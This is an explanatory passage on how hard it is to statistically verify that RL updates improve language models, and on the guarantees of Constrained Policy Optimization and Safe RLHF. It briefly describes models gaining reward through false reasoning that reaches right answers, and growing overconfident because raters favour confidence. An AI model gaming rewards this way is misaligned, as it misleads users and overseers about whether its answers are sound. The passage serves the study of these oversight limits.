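Suppose the old policy succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 51%. We want at most a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The corresponding points of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of independent runs needed for each policy is

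n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 31,000

That is nearly four times the 8,192 answers that Open-Reasoner-Zero generated for each training step. Testing every update this way would take more computation than the training itself. Even if 1,000 updates had no effect, about 50 of them would still pass the test.

Testing both policies on the same prompts helps because differences in difficulty then cancel. If half the prompts have a success rate near 10% and half near 90%, about 11,000 answers per policy are enough to detect an average gain of one point on those prompts. Larger gains need far fewer samples. For example, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes only about 300 independent runs per policy. So a developer can often show that a whole training run improved the model, at least on prompts like those in the test, even if they can't show that any single update did.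 If the developer picks the best of many checkpoints, the final comparison needs fresh prompts because the chosen checkpoint's score will partly reflect luck.

### Limits on harmful behaviour

Some methods try to keep harmful behaviour below a limit while they raise the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* gives each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected total cost to d. It proves that after an update the cost is at most

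d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the limit on the average KL divergence and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cost can exceed its limit by 1,400 times ε_C. Even this weak guarantee assumes the true cost advantage. In practice the algorithm estimates it with a critic, and if the critic fails to recognise that an action leads to harm, an update can make that action more likely while the predicted cost stays within the limit.

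*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. It trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harmlessness. PPO then uses one critic for each. The training objective is the reward minus a multiple of the cost, and the multiple grows while the average cost is too high.

Guaranteeing that each update respects the limit would depend on the accuracy assumption here too. But the average cost is computed from the cost model's direct scores of finished answers, so a violation that shows up in those scores remains visible even if the critic is inaccurate. An inaccurate critic can only slow or misdirect the correction. The larger weakness is that the limit applies to an average. *Safe RLHF* gives harmless answers negative costs, so many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

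Rare harm can also go unnoticed. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 1,000 contains no harmful answer 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 test answers with no harmful ones, and a reliable way to recognise harm.

Perfect critics and exact updates would not remove that last requirement, because the theorems are about the reward and cost used in training. If a program checks only the final number, a right answer reached by false reasoning earns full reward. If raters prefer confident answers, a model whose reward improves monotonically may grow steadily more confident whether or not its answers are right.
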